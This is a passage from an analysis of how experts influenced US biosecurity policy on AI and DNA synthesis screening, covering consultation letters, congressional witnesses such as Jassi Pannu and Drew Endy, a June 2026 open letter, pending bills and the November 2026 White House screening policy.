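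The center is more likely to have influenced the provision on data sharing. A person who wants a dangerous piece of DNA can split it into fragments, order each from a different supplier and join them later. No supplier sees the whole order, and the 2024 framework did not fully address this problem. According to Hopkins, data sharing was one of the center's main recommendations for the new screening framework. The center gave that advice separately, so if it influenced the provision, it probably did so outside the consultation.

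The match is also imperfect. Hopkins wanted NIST to choose an outside body to run a database of suspicious orders, which suppliers could report to but not search. The White House chose OSTP as the convener and wrote about suspicious customers but not split sequences. The designers' closest proposal is Baker and Church's log, but that would record every sequence anyone makes. DNA suppliers or officials could also have thought of data sharing themselves, since they know the problem firsthand.

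The consultation also removed the most useful evidence of a comment's influence, which is attribution in the Plan. The Johns Hopkins and NTI letters both state, in almost identical wording, that the government may reuse their contents "without attribution", which suggests that the organisers had asked for the statement. An official could therefore have copied a paragraph into the Plan without naming its author, so the lack of credit there does not show that no comment was used.

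Even proposals included in the Plan were not guaranteed quick action. The Plan makes recommendations to agencies, and in July 2026, a year after its release, the Congressional Research Service still could not determine whether OSTP had revised or replaced the screening framework.

### What research on public comments can show

Researchers have studied these consultations by comparing the topics of comments with those of the resulting policy, looking for signs that officials responded, and examining the evidence commenters supplied. None of the studies was about biosecurity, so applying them to a small group of experts requires some care.

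#### Whose topics appear in the Plan?

In *Whose Voice Counts?*, Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues (2026) compared the topics in the Action Plan with those that individuals, academics, companies and others raised in their letters to the consultation. They used topic modelling, in which software finds groups of words that tend to occur together. The Plan mostly reflected the private sector's concerns with security, policy and development. Individuals had written more about how AI would affect their lives, and their concerns were less prominent in the Plan.

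A crude check supports the finding about individuals. About 95% of their submissions concerned copyright, yet copyright appears in none of the Plan's section headings, while biosecurity has its own section. The White House evidently did not choose topics by the number of comments they received, which is mildly encouraging for a field too small to submit the most.

But topic modelling is a poor way to detect a small field's influence. It would probably group a few letters about DNA synthesis under a general topic such as security. Karakanta and colleagues associate that topic with the private sector, but the two biosecurity letters came from a university center and a non-profit. Similar topics also don't show who influenced whom.

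In *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) used close reading and computer analysis to study submissions from technology companies, investors, universities and civil society groups. They found that companies broadly favoured American leadership and light regulation but disagreed among themselves, while civil society groups stressed risk, trust and accountability. The biosecurity letters did not fit this division, because they combined warnings of a severe risk with promises of competitiveness and light regulation. The researchers wrote while the government was still finalising the Plan, so they could not compare the final version with what commenters had requested.

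#### Do officials respond?

In *Talking to a Brick Wall*, Aaronson (2025) studied the National Telecommunications and Information Administration's 2024 consultation on AI models whose weights anyone can download. She sorted the 326 distinct comments by type of author and examined how the agency had sought comments and what it did with them. Individuals sent 74% of the comments, firms 9%, and think tanks and research institutions 8%. The agency had asked about 52 questions, and most commenters did not answer most of them. The agency barely referred to the comments in its final report, and it cancelled a planned discussion with Aaronson about the process.

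Aaronson's title is a little too strong for her evidence. She studied the process more than the content of the comments, so she did not test whether particular requests appeared in the agency's recommendations. She also found one sign that officials had listened. In a speech six days before the deadline, the agency's head said that officials had already learned from the commenters, as a group, to compare the risks of open models with those of closed models and existing information. Aaronson shows that an expert who writes a careful letter may never get an answer, but not that officials ignored the letter.

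*Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) used the same consultation as its American case, so the two studies are not independent. Aaronson and Moreno compared it with consultations on AI in Australia, which drew 510 submissions, and Colombia, which drew 73. They asked five questions about each: how the government sought comments, what background it provided, how widely it publicised the consultation, who replied, and whether officials showed that they had used the replies. They concluded that all three governments heard from too narrow a group and did not appear responsive to it.

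Aaronson and Moreno mainly test whether commenters resemble the population, which is the wrong test for a technical question about protein models, on which most people have no opinion. Their comparison between countries is more useful. In Colombia, academics sent 42 of the 73 responses, yet Aaronson and Moreno found little sign that the government was responsive, so sending a large share of the comments doesn't guarantee influence. In Australia, besides taking written comments, officials held 11 roundtables and an online town hall but published no details of who attended. An expert group could have had far more influence at a roundtable than through its letter, and a study of written comments would miss that.

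#### What evidence do experts supply?

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) studied the sources that commenters cited to officials. They collected 13,698 comments on 40 federal requests and proposed rules about AI that had each led to some government response. After they removed duplicates, very short comments and other unsuitable files, 2,664 comments remained, apparently from 26 of the 40 requests and proposed rules. They used language models to extract the cited sources and checked samples by hand.

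For comments of equal length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses, and civil society groups cited 2.3 times as many. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses. About 42% of the citations to research were to preprints, which matter in a field that moves as fast as protein design. Reliance on preprints did not differ reliably between types of commenter.

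This suggests that academic designers could offer officials something that companies mostly don't. A survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency officials, cited by Tran and colleagues, found that they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. But officials can find a comment useful without changing their decisions. Another study that Tran and colleagues describe examined 854 federal rules and found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Those agencies had to consider comments because they were making rules, whereas the organisers of the Action Plan consultation did not.

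Tran and colleagues did not measure the effect on officials, partly because many of the consultations have led to no regulation. They found that 38 commenters, including civil society groups, companies and universities, accounted for 55% of all citations to a commenter's own organisation. The researchers argue that commenters who rely on their own work narrow the evidence that officials see. In the Johns Hopkins letter on the Action Plan, more than a dozen of the 70 footnotes cite the center's own papers, letters, meetings or website. Self-citation is hard to avoid in a field this small, because the people qualified to advise the government have often written much of the literature.

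## Who is called to testify, and what do legislators take from it?

Congressional committees choose their witnesses, while anyone can send a comment letter. Witnesses get a few minutes of lawmakers' attention and a place in the official record. Six of the main hearings on AI and biology between 2023 and 2026 had 21 witnesses, none of whom built biological AI models as their main job.

### How a hearing works

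The committee or subcommittee chair, a member of the majority party, chooses a hearing's subject and most of its witnesses. The minority party can usually name at least one. Staff draw up the lists and often talk to potential witnesses first, so they usually know what a witness will say.

Legislators also like witnesses who understand government. At a Senate hearing on technology and national security in September 2023, Senator Maggie Hassan introduced three policy experts who had all worked as officials (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, *Advanced Technology*, 2023). Senator Mitt Romney particularly wanted to hear from them because he thought the "luminaries" who had been briefing senators were further from the details.

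Outside groups suggest witnesses to congressional committees. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Proposed Congressional Hearings on the Recommendations of the 2024 National Blueprint* (2024) outlined hearings on all 36 of the commission's recommendations, including one on AI and the life sciences. For each of the first nine, the commission suggested committees, witnesses and questions. Almost all the suggested witnesses were current or former officials. The commission suggested its own co-chairs as witnesses for a hearing on Congress's biodefence agenda.

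Committees also call witnesses who have already testified to other legislators, so a protein designer who has never worked in Washington is unlikely to be invited. Gerald Parker of Texas A&M University, an ex officio member of the commission, testified to a House subcommittee alongside NTI's Jaime Yassif in October 2023 and to a Senate committee nine months later.

Witnesses have most control over their written testimony. They can make detailed requests, cite evidence and suggest which agency should do the work. Staff can return to the text when they draft a bill. In the House, witnesses from outside government must disclose related federal grants and contracts. At the hearing, witnesses summarise their testimony in about five minutes. Members then ask questions, usually for five minutes each, and choose which of a witness's points to discuss.

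After a hearing, members can send witnesses more questions in writing. This suits technical subjects because witnesses have time to check their answers, but few people read them. After a Senate hearing on 11 July 2024 about risky virus research, the written questions and Parker's answers took up 12 pages, starting on page 916 of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Risky Research* (2025).

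A bill that resembles a witness's advice may also predate it. Senator Rand Paul introduced his Risky Research Review Act the day before the July 2024 hearing. It would create an independent board to approve high-risk research before the government funds it. One witness, former public health official Robert Redfield, had already endorsed the bill. Parker also recommended an independent authority and added that the idea was not new. The hearing still gave the bill publicity and expert support.

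### Twenty-one witnesses at six hearings

Of the six hearings, two were about the dangers of AI in general, one was about risky virus research, and three were about biotechnology or biosecurity. Witnesses at both AI hearings raised biological weapons. Congress held other hearings on related subjects, such as *Growing Stakes* (2024), the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's session on the bioeconomy. Each witness is listed with the job they held at the time.

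Most of the witnesses' names come from committees' own records, including House Science Committee Democrats' *Pursuing the Golden Age of Innovation* (2025) and the House Science Committee's *Balancing Biotechnology Innovation and Biosecurity* (2026). The December 2025 panel is slightly less certain because the committee's summary quotes only Jassi Pannu and Matthew McKnight. The Congressional Hearing Database's *Congressional Witnesses* lists James Diggans and Fiona Havers between those two. It doesn't name the hearing, but they were very probably the other witnesses.

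| Hearing | Academic designers | Companies | Biosecurity specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 July 2023, Senate: principles for regulating AI | None | Dario Amodei (Anthropic) | None | Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell (AI professors) |
| 19 September 2023, Senate: technology and national security | None | None | None | Gregory Allen (CSIS), Jeff Alstott (RAND), Dewey Murdick (CSET) |
| 11 July 2024, Senate: risky virus research | None | None | Gerald Parker (Texas A&M), Kevin Esvelt (MIT) | Carrie Wolinetz (Lewis-Burke Associates), Robert Redfield (former CDC director) |
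| 5 June 2025, House: biotechnology strategy | None | None | None | Drew Endy (Stanford), Deborah Gracio (Pacific Northwest National Laboratory), Stephen Techtmann (Michigan Tech), Kelvin Lee (biomanufacturing institute) |
| 17 December 2025, House: biosecurity, AI and biology | None | James Diggans (Twist Bioscience), Matthew McKnight (Ginkgo Bioworks) | Jassi Pannu (Johns Hopkins) | Fiona Havers (formerly CDC) |
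| 16 September 2026, House: biotechnology and biosecurity | None | None | Gigi Gronvall (Johns Hopkins) | Anemone Franz (American Enterprise Institute), Joshua Hodges (Hoover Institution) |
| Total | 0 | 3 | 4 | 14 |

Four witnesses, including Bengio, Diggans and McKnight, come close to being model builders. Bengio is a pioneer of deep learning and has co-written research on designing biological sequences with AI, but senators called him to discuss AI in general. Diggans trained as a computational biologist. He has worked on algorithms meant to infer a customer's intent from an order for short pieces of DNA, according to GESDA's short biography *James Diggans* (2025). McKnight manages the biosecurity business of a company that uses machine learning to analyse DNA samples.

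Esvelt is the hardest to classify. He developed a method of laboratory evolution, in which a protein changes over many quick generations inside bacteria until it does what the scientist wants. This produces new proteins, but nobody computes their sequences, and the method does not need AI. By 2024 he was also well known for his warnings about engineered pandemics and had co-founded SecureBio.

On a generous count, three of the 21 witnesses were model builders: Bengio, Diggans and McKnight. None of the three spoke for the university laboratories that make and publish protein design tools. At the December 2025 hearing, a DNA supplier could explain how screening works, but nobody could describe from experience what a compulsory test would cost a laboratory with a dozen students.

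### How the choice of witnesses frames a subject

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024, including the one with Amodei, Bengio and Russell. She grouped passages of testimony by theme and identified three ideas that industry witnesses promoted and senators adopted: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop its development, and that American companies' success serves the nation's values.

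She found that senators dropped the witnesses' caveats. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told them he hoped future tools would help cure cancer but said that current ones could not. At the next hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal included curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

Leach's evidence for industry dominance is weaker. She writes that the participants were overwhelmingly from the technology industry, and in one passage she counts ten industry representatives out of 16. But she also reports that 21 people testified, which would put industry at just under half. She set out to find framings that favour industry and had no hearings with different panels for comparison, so she cannot show that the senators got these framings from the witnesses. Russell, an academic who has called for a pause in AI development, gave the largest estimate of AI's benefits, $14 quadrillion.

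The hearings on biology had fewer company witnesses, but the choice of panel still affected what lawmakers heard. In September 2023, Allen told senators that gene editing had become so cheap and simple that even amateurs could modify a virus's genes. Alstott went further, saying that existing AI could help people plan and carry out attacks that would cause pandemics. The panel had no laboratory biologist to explain how much difficult work remains after someone edits a gene. Four months later, RAND, Alstott's employer, published an experiment in which language models did not significantly improve teams' plans for a biological attack.

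By 2025 the usual subject was competition with China. At the June hearing that year, the subcommittee's chairman stressed American leadership and the work of NIST (Obernolte, in *Opening Statement of Research and Technology Subcommittee Chairman Jay Obernolte*). The September 2026 hearing was subtitled "Securing U.S. Leadership in a Global Race". Its organisers had just asked federal agencies about gaps in biotechnology security and any extra powers the agencies needed, according to the House Science Committee's *Babin, McCormick Seek Information on Federal Biotechnology Research and Security*. This framing suits witnesses who want research funding or security measures better than it suits those who want to explain why a model should be free for anyone in the world to download.

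### Jassi Pannu's five requests

The December 2025 hearing dealt most directly with AI and biology. Pannu, a physician and senior scholar at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, had previously developed AI diagnostics at Google. She made five requests of Congress in *Testimony of Jassi Pannu, MD* (2025), and eleven months later Congress had not fully granted any of them.

| Pannu's request | Closest federal step by November 2026 |
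|---|---|
| Let CAISI define which biological AI models are risky enough to need oversight | A Senate bill on NIST standards and tests for AI |
| Fund CAISI to track what language models, AI agents and laboratory robots can do in biology | A group of agencies, led by OSTP, to monitor AI and biology |
| Have OSTP write a framework for controls on biological data | None from OSTP; a bill with tiered access, which senators had already planned |
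| Make sure that new biosafety rules at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) cover agents and toxins designed with AI | A ban on federal funding for making the most dangerous agents, including from computer designs |
| Pass a law on gene synthesis | A Senate bill, and a screening policy for recipients of federal life sciences funding |

The first request would have affected academic designers most. Pannu wanted CAISI to list the dangerous abilities of biological models and review the list at least every six months. CAISI would also develop tests for use before anyone built a risky model and again before its release. The results would determine which safeguards a developer needed. She suggested that if a future model could design many kinds of working viruses, the government might require its developers to withhold the code and weights. She stressed that only a narrow set of models should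 face such rules.

Congress has not enacted a law of this kind. The closest bill that the Congressional Research Service describes, S. 3952, would have NIST develop standards and evaluation tools for AI and would guard against the use of AI to make biological and other weapons. The bill is mainly meant to support research and innovation.

The monitoring group that Nextgov described partly fulfils the second request, but Pannu had wanted CAISI, whose staff test models, to do the work. Agencies that meet to follow developments may learn much less than a team that runs its own experiments.

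Pannu's fourth request concerned a technical problem with NIH's biosafety guidelines that few members would have noticed on their own. The guidelines assume that a scientist deliberately chooses each genetic change, so a reviewer can judge the risk in advance, but a generative model may propose changes that nobody chose. Scientists had recently used AI to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and then made working viruses from them. She wanted NIH to decide when a human expert should review such designs.

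The July 2026 research policy addresses part of this problem, because its funding ban covers dangerous agents that begin as computer designs. But her question applies to any agent or toxin designed with AI, including the many that are not nearly dangerous enough to fall under the ban. President Trump had ordered the policy seven months before she testified, so its overlap with her testimony is weak evidence that she influenced it.

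#### The designers' promises as evidence

Pannu cited the protein designers' 2024 commitments, along with AI companies' 2023 promises, to show that both groups had taken steps towards oversight. She noted that the designers had promised to evaluate their models for safety. But a few paragraphs earlier, she had written that developers were releasing better biological models, often without basic safety assessments. Together, the two passages suggest that the promise had not changed developers' practices enough, which strengthens her case for government tests.

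Pannu also cited the signatories' promise to buy only from suppliers that screen as evidence that researchers supported universal screening. Promising to limit one's own purchases is not quite the same as supporting a law that binds every supplier, although the designers had suggested that signatories could keep their promise partly by backing such policies. Her reading was reasonable, but nobody on the panel could add that the same scientists had warned against using safety as an excuse to limit open science.

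Designers' research also reached the subcommittee through her footnotes. To show how current models might be misused, she cited studies by people who build or use them, such as those on forecasting how viruses evolve and getting past screening software. Only four of her 32 references were to work by her own team or center. The scientists behind the other studies supplied much of the evidence but had no part in deciding what Congress should do about it.

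#### What members asked her

Representative Russ Fulcher, a Republican, asked Pannu which parts of Trump's May 2025 order on biological research would do most to stop these threats, and what else Congress should do. She answered that Congress could advance the legislation the order called for, which would make gene synthesis screening mandatory nationwide. She added that members could ask OSTP for its overdue policy on dangerous gain-of-function research. Her answer covered only one of her five requests, the one the President had already endorsed.

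The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *O&I Subcommittee Holds Hearing on AI and Biotechnology* excerpts three exchanges, and that is the only one with Pannu. The committee's Republican majority chose the excerpts, so members may have discussed her other requests in parts of the hearing that it left out. In the other two excerpts, McKnight told members how AI could help identify an unfamiliar pathogen in a DNA sample and described his company's tools for the job. Pannu mentioned in her testimony that Ginkgo had just won a $47 million federal contract to build an automated laboratory. McKnight clearly knew the technology, but he also had products to sell to the government.

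The senior Democrats had other priorities. Pallone (2025), in *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery*, refused to "play along" with the Republicans' choice of subject and turned to health insurance. Clarke (2025) acknowledged that AI and biosecurity mattered, but criticised Republicans for not holding hearings on the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. In June 2025, Representative Zoe Lofgren had similarly used a biotechnology hearing to attack the administration's cuts to science, according to FASEB's *Washington Update*.

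#### Where the screening bill came from

By mid-February 2026, less than two months after the hearing, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar had introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which would set national standards for gene synthesis screening. The bill takes up Pannu's request, but it would very probably have appeared without her testimony. Senators rarely write a complex bill in a few weeks over Christmas, and Trump's order had already asked for a legislative proposal in May 2025. Senator Edward Markey and Representatives Anna Eshoo and Julia Brownley had worked on the subject even before that order (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026).

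### Drew Endy's measurement laboratory

Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, asked Congress for something much less common, a separate Biological Measurement Laboratory at NIST. NIST has one large laboratory for measurement in physics and another for chemistry, but its biology work is done in two modest divisions inside the chemistry laboratory. Endy first made the request in February 2025 to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, and repeated it at the House hearing that June.

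In November 2025, the commission made a "Bio-Measurement Laboratory" its fourth most urgent recommendation. In May 2026, House members from both parties introduced the SCALE Biology Act, which Endy says took up the same idea. When he testified to a Senate subcommittee in July 2026, he pointed out that the laboratory still did not exist and asked for it a third time (Endy (2026), in *Measures for Victory*).

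This is better evidence of influence than the screening bill. The request was specific, the commission adopted it within nine months under nearly the same name, and a bill followed. The main weakness is that the account of this sequence comes from Endy, and a witness has good reason to present later proposals as agreement with him. NIST's own scientists or other biologists may have wanted the same laboratory. If Endy did make a difference, the commission may have mattered more than the House hearing, since he went to the commission first.

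The kind of request probably mattered too. Endy asked for a public laboratory that would serve industry and help the United States set global standards, without requiring anyone to stop doing anything. Pannu's main request would have given a government body authority over models that developers can now release as they like. Lawmakers who had framed biotechnology as a race could support Endy's proposal without settling how dangerous the models are.

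### Witnesses whose views lawmakers already know

Franz supported the Cotton and Klobuchar bill in the Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* (2026), seven months before she testified to the House Science subcommittee. Staff who looked her up would have known where she stood on screening. Besides testifying at his own hearing, Diggans spoke alongside Senator Todd Young at a Capitol Hill discussion about biosecurity and AI, according to NTI's *Risky Business*.

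The biotechnology commission that Young leads has given lawmakers more ideas than any single witness has. A University of Virginia researcher wrote in *Biotech policy is getting attention on the Hill* (2025) that the commission had turned a slogan about biotechnology into "a legislative checklist". The commission's proposals were already appearing in House bills and in that year's defence bill, which included provisions to make military-funded biological data usable for AI.

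In August 2026 the commission's vice chair, Michelle Rozo, testified to a Senate health subcommittee about biotechnology and national security (Rozo (2026), in *Prepared testimony of Dr. Michelle Rozo*). Young chaired the subcommittee and presumably knew what his vice chair on the commission would recommend, but the hearing let her make the case to other senators and put it on the record.

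## What did the open letter of June 2026 achieve?

Late on 3 June 2026, a group of scientists, AI executives, DNA suppliers and security experts published an open letter asking Congress to make synthesis screening compulsory. People who publish an open letter can address every legislator at once and choose what to ask for, whereas a witness speaks to one committee on a subject its chair has chosen. Famous signatures also help to get the letter into the newspapers. Six of the 21 witnesses at the main hearings on AI and biology signed: Dario Amodei, James Diggans, Drew Endy, Kevin Esvelt, Matthew McKnight and Gerald Parker.

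### Organisers and signatories

The Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), two think tanks that work on technology policy, organised the letter, according to *Open Letter* (2026), an article in the biotechnology magazine GEN that includes the full text. FAI lists 69 main signatories and 58 additional ones, 127 in total. The first four headings in this table come from a second copy of the letter, whose list of main signatories differs from FAI's by two names.

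| Group | Signatories | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | 20 | The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI; Meta's chief AI officer |
| DNA synthesis industry | 10 | Executives of Twist Bioscience, Ansa Biotechnologies and ATUM |
| Life sciences and biotechnology | 19 | David Baker; Drew Endy; Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security |
| National security and policy | 20 | Former White House biodefence officials; think tank staff; two founders of Sentinel Bio |
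| Additional signatories | 58 | Mostly university scientists |
| Total | 127 | |

Few of the 127 signatories build biological AI models, whereas 186 developers had signed the 2024 commitments. Baker seems to be the only academic protein designer among the 69 main signatories, although they also include Demis Hassabis, who shared the Nobel Prize with him and runs the company that built AlphaFold. The additional signatories include Eric Nguyen, the first author of the paper on the DNA model Evo, who now runs a start-up. George Church, who joined Baker in proposing a log of all synthetic DNA, is not on the list. The best-known designer, Baker, agreed with the request, but nothing in the published accounts shows that designers helped to write it.

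Several signatories had a commercial interest in the outcome. Eight of the ten signatories from the synthesis industry worked for three DNA suppliers, and a law would make their less careful competitors bear the same costs. Another, Kevin Flyangolts, runs Aclid, which sells screening software and would gain customers. Six of the 127 signatories worked for the organisers or an affiliate.

### One request, with the details left open

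The signatories wanted a law requiring suppliers of synthetic DNA and RNA to check orders for sequences of concern, verify that customers are legitimate before shipping, and keep records of orders and sequences. Manufacturers of synthesis machines would also have to check requests and customers. The signatories asked Congress to act "this session" and invited states to consider their own requirements, based on existing federal and industry guidelines so that the rules would not conflict.

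They based their argument only partly on AI. They wrote that AI systems now do better than virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures in the virologists' own specialities, and that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons might "meaningfully erode". They conceded that the evidence on current threats was "genuinely mixed", and added that the case for screening did not depend on any particular view of AI.

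The signatories did not ask for any rule on AI models. The Johns Hopkins center had spent two years asking for tests of risky biological models before release and limits on the most sensitive data, but the letter its director signed included neither request. The signatories also did not specify how short a sequence suppliers should screen, how long they should keep records, which agency should be in charge or what would happen to a supplier that ignored the law.

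These gaps probably made the coalition possible. Sayash Kapoor, a co-author of *AI Snake Oil*, signed alongside chief executives whose claims he has often doubted, and the signatories included both people who favour open models and people who worry about them. A clause on testing models would have lost some signatories, and a fixed penalty might have lost others. But such a general request makes the letter's influence harder to detect, because almost any screening law would match it.

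The signatories differed even on state legislation. One of them, writing in The Scientist (*It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*), praised California for considering its own screening bill, Assembly Bill 1864, but argued for a single strong federal standard and warned that a patchwork of state rules would be "easy to route around".

### Press coverage and a senator's questions

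The organisers had prepared for publicity. Ben Brooks, a signatory affiliated with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, mentioned an exclusive in the *Wall Street Journal* and hoped that the letter would "help to spur progress on the Hill", according to Berkman Klein's *An Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026). The next day, Christine Wormuth, the president of NTI and a former Secretary of the Army, published her reasons for signing. She called screening a "practical, effective solution" at a time when new tools were outpacing safeguards.

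Some of the coverage went beyond the organisers' text. Quartz (2026) repeated what Diggans, of Twist Bioscience, had told *Wired*, that a company that can synthesise DNA should understand what it is making and for whom. It also mentioned that opponents of a mandate question how anyone would decide which sequences to restrict. In July, Nextgov mentioned the letter in its report on the new policy for high-risk research, although that policy concerned experiments and not DNA orders, evidently because journalists found the combination of names memorable.

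The first clear response from a lawmaker came on 24 June, three weeks after publication. Senator Jon Ossoff, a Democrat from Georgia, wrote to Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP, and quoted the open letter in his second paragraph. Ossoff (2026) pointed out that more than 400 days had passed since President Trump ordered a new screening framework, which OSTP should have finished within 90 days. He asked Kratsios to say by 17 July whether the framework existed, when OSTP would release it, and what extra legal powers the office needed from Congress.

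Ossoff's letter is good evidence that the open letter contributed to his concern, because he named it as a reason. In a footnote, he also cited Microsoft's study of screening software, which Baker had helped to start, so protein designers reached him through both the open letter they signed and the study. But Ossoff was asking questions, not making policy, and a single senator in the minority party cannot force the White House to answer.

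### Two bills in Congress

The open letter could not have prompted the Senate bill, S. 3741, because Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced it on 29 January 2026, four months before the letter appeared. The bill, the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), would require the Secretary of Commerce to issue regulations on the security of DNA and RNA synthesis. The letter's signatories knew legislation was pending, since they applauded "the legislative efforts currently underway".

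The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's call to reform biosecurity oversight partly inspired the bill, according to *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step* (Evans, Lim and Jeffery, 2026), written for the Federation of American Scientists. The commission then endorsed the bill, as did EBRC and four companies (Twist, Aclid, Ginkgo Bioworks and Integrated DNA Technologies), according to the Office of Senator Cotton. People from EBRC, Twist, Aclid and Integrated DNA Technologies later signed the open letter. The letter therefore largely gathered new and more famous supporters for a bill that the industry and the engineering biologists had already backed.

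The House bill, H.R. 10197, may instead have come after the letter. The House numbers bills in the order members introduce them, and a number above 10,000 suggests a date late in the two-year Congress. If the bill did come after the letter, the letter might have encouraged its sponsors. NTI describes both bills as bipartisan but does not explain what prompted either one.

The signatories' most precise demand, a law "this session", is very unlikely to be met. Neither bill had passed by 12 November, and both still appeared to be pending in early December. Any bill that has not become law when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. NTI now hopes the sponsors will merge the two bills and get the result passed early in the next Congress.

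Congress often takes years over a bill, so the delay does not prove that the letter had no effect. It may have won over members who will vote next year. In her August 2026 policy brief, Hopkins listed familiar obstacles, congressional gridlock and the limits of agencies' legal powers, among the main difficulties for screening.

### The White House policy of November 2026

On 5 November, five months after the letter, the White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6). The President had ordered the policy thirteen months before the letter, so the letter did not initiate it.

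Executive Order 14292 of May 2025 had already called for "verifiable" screening and a review at least every four years. It also set the penalties and asked for proposals to extend screening to research without federal funding. Several groups advised OSTP on how to carry out the order. Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted the screening condition to cover whole institutions and all federally funded research that uses synthetic DNA, including agriculture and industrial biotechnology.

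#### How the policy works

Researchers with federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and synthesis machines from an "Adherent Supplier". The health department, working with the agriculture department, will publish a list of these suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research institutions. The supplier passes any order of 50 or more nucleotides to a screener, a service that compares the sequence with a list of dangerous ones. NIST maintains this list of sequences, verifies the screeners, and will test both screeners and suppliers by trying to get past their checks. Screeners report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers report any concerns they cannot resolve.

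The requirements take effect in stages over 340 days, the last in October 2027. The next table compares the policy with the letter and with earlier federal policy and guidance.

| Feature | Open letter, June 2026 | In place or ordered before the letter | NSTM-6, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | All suppliers and machine manufacturers in the United States | Purchases by recipients of federal life sciences funding | The same purchases |
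| Customer checks | Verify legitimacy before shipping | Assess every customer's identity; verify the use of any sequence of concern | Verify customers and report flagged orders |
| Records | Orders and sequence data, for no stated period | Eight years in older health department guidance; three under the 2024 framework | At least eight years |
| Benchtop machines | Manufacturers check requests and customers | Health department guidance recommends both | New machines refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited offline use |
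| Penalties | None specified | Loss of funding and up to five years without more | The same, backed by the law against defrauding the government |

The signatories made the least progress on their main demand, a rule for every supplier. NSTM-6 works through research grants and does not cover private laboratories, companies or individuals, so a supplier with no federally funded customers has little reason to pay for screening. NTI notes that the policy encourages wider use but provides no way to achieve it. A future president can also revise the policy without asking Congress.

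The bills are closer to the letter here. The synthesis companies that endorsed legislation wanted it to cover the whole American market. Klobuchar said the Senate bill would ensure that companies know who their customers are and how they will use the material. That bill works through regulations, so the Commerce Department would decide much of the detail on records, machines and enforcement after the bill became law. NTI prefers a merger of the two bills that would cover every supplier, reseller and manufacturer of benchtop machines, whether or not the buyer had a federal grant. It would give the Commerce Department a year to write binding rules and have NIST test screeners against AI-designed sequences.

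#### How much the policy could owe to the letter

The new policy's most important change is that NIST will check suppliers, who vouched for themselves under the 2024 framework. The signatories did not ask for this, but engineering biologists had a year earlier. In *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening elements of EO 14292*, published in June 2025, Mackelprang (2025) recommended on behalf of EBRC that federal grantees buy only from suppliers that had passed an outside assessment of their sequence screening. She wanted the rule in force by January 2026. That request is more likely to have influenced the policy than anything in the letter, though it too followed an order that already called for verifiable screening.

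The letter could more plausibly have affected the timing. OSTP was ten months late when the letter appeared, and the involvement of AI executives and a Nobel laureate, along with a senator's questions, may have made further delay embarrassing. But OSTP was already working through its overdue tasks. In July it released the policy on high-risk research, which the same executive order had required. It would probably have finished the other late policy even without the letter.

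No official is on record as crediting the letter, and the people with the most reason to credit it have not done so either. Two founders of Sentinel Bio signed it, but Monrad and colleagues did not mention it when they thanked unnamed champions inside and outside government the day after the White House acted. They may have meant the letter's organisers, or equally the officials who wrote the policy.

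### Where the request for records came from

Recordkeeping is the part of the letter that most resembles a protein designer's idea, the log that Baker and Church proposed in 2024. Like Baker and Church, the signatories wanted investigators to be able to trace a threat "back to its source" if it got past screening, and they argued that knowing this was possible would discourage misuse.

Record-keeping is a much older practice. In November 2009 the health department published a draft of its first guidance for suppliers, *Screening Framework Guidance for Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA Providers* (HHS, 2009). The final version, from 2010, recommended that suppliers keep customers' orders for at least eight years, the same period as in NSTM-6. Later guidance recommended that everyone who handles a sequence of concern keep a record of each transfer, according to ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*.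 The CDC prepared a form that suppliers could use to declare that they followed the 2024 framework, which set a minimum of three years on the form. The White House therefore seems to have returned to the 2010 figure. The signatories acknowledged that many of the largest suppliers already kept records voluntarily.

Neither the letter nor the policy includes the designers' distinctive idea, an archive shared by all suppliers. A shared archive would matter most for orders split among suppliers, because if each supplier keeps its own files, investigators first have to work out which suppliers to ask. The signatories had split orders in mind, since they wanted records to help even when "individual sequences would not raise concern in isolation". Baker and Church may have helped to make tracing a respectable argument, and Baker's signature is consistent with that, but the eight-year rule would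 almost certainly exist without them.

### Attention to suppliers and attention to models

Some of the best-known signatories run the companies whose products have made biosecurity more urgent, yet they asked Congress to regulate others. Critics can argue that this is convenient, because an AI company's chief executive can appear in the newspapers as a supporter of regulation that would barely affect the company. Congress also has little time for technical bills, so members who had passed one on DNA might feel that they had dealt with AI and biology, and leave the harder question of testing models for another year.

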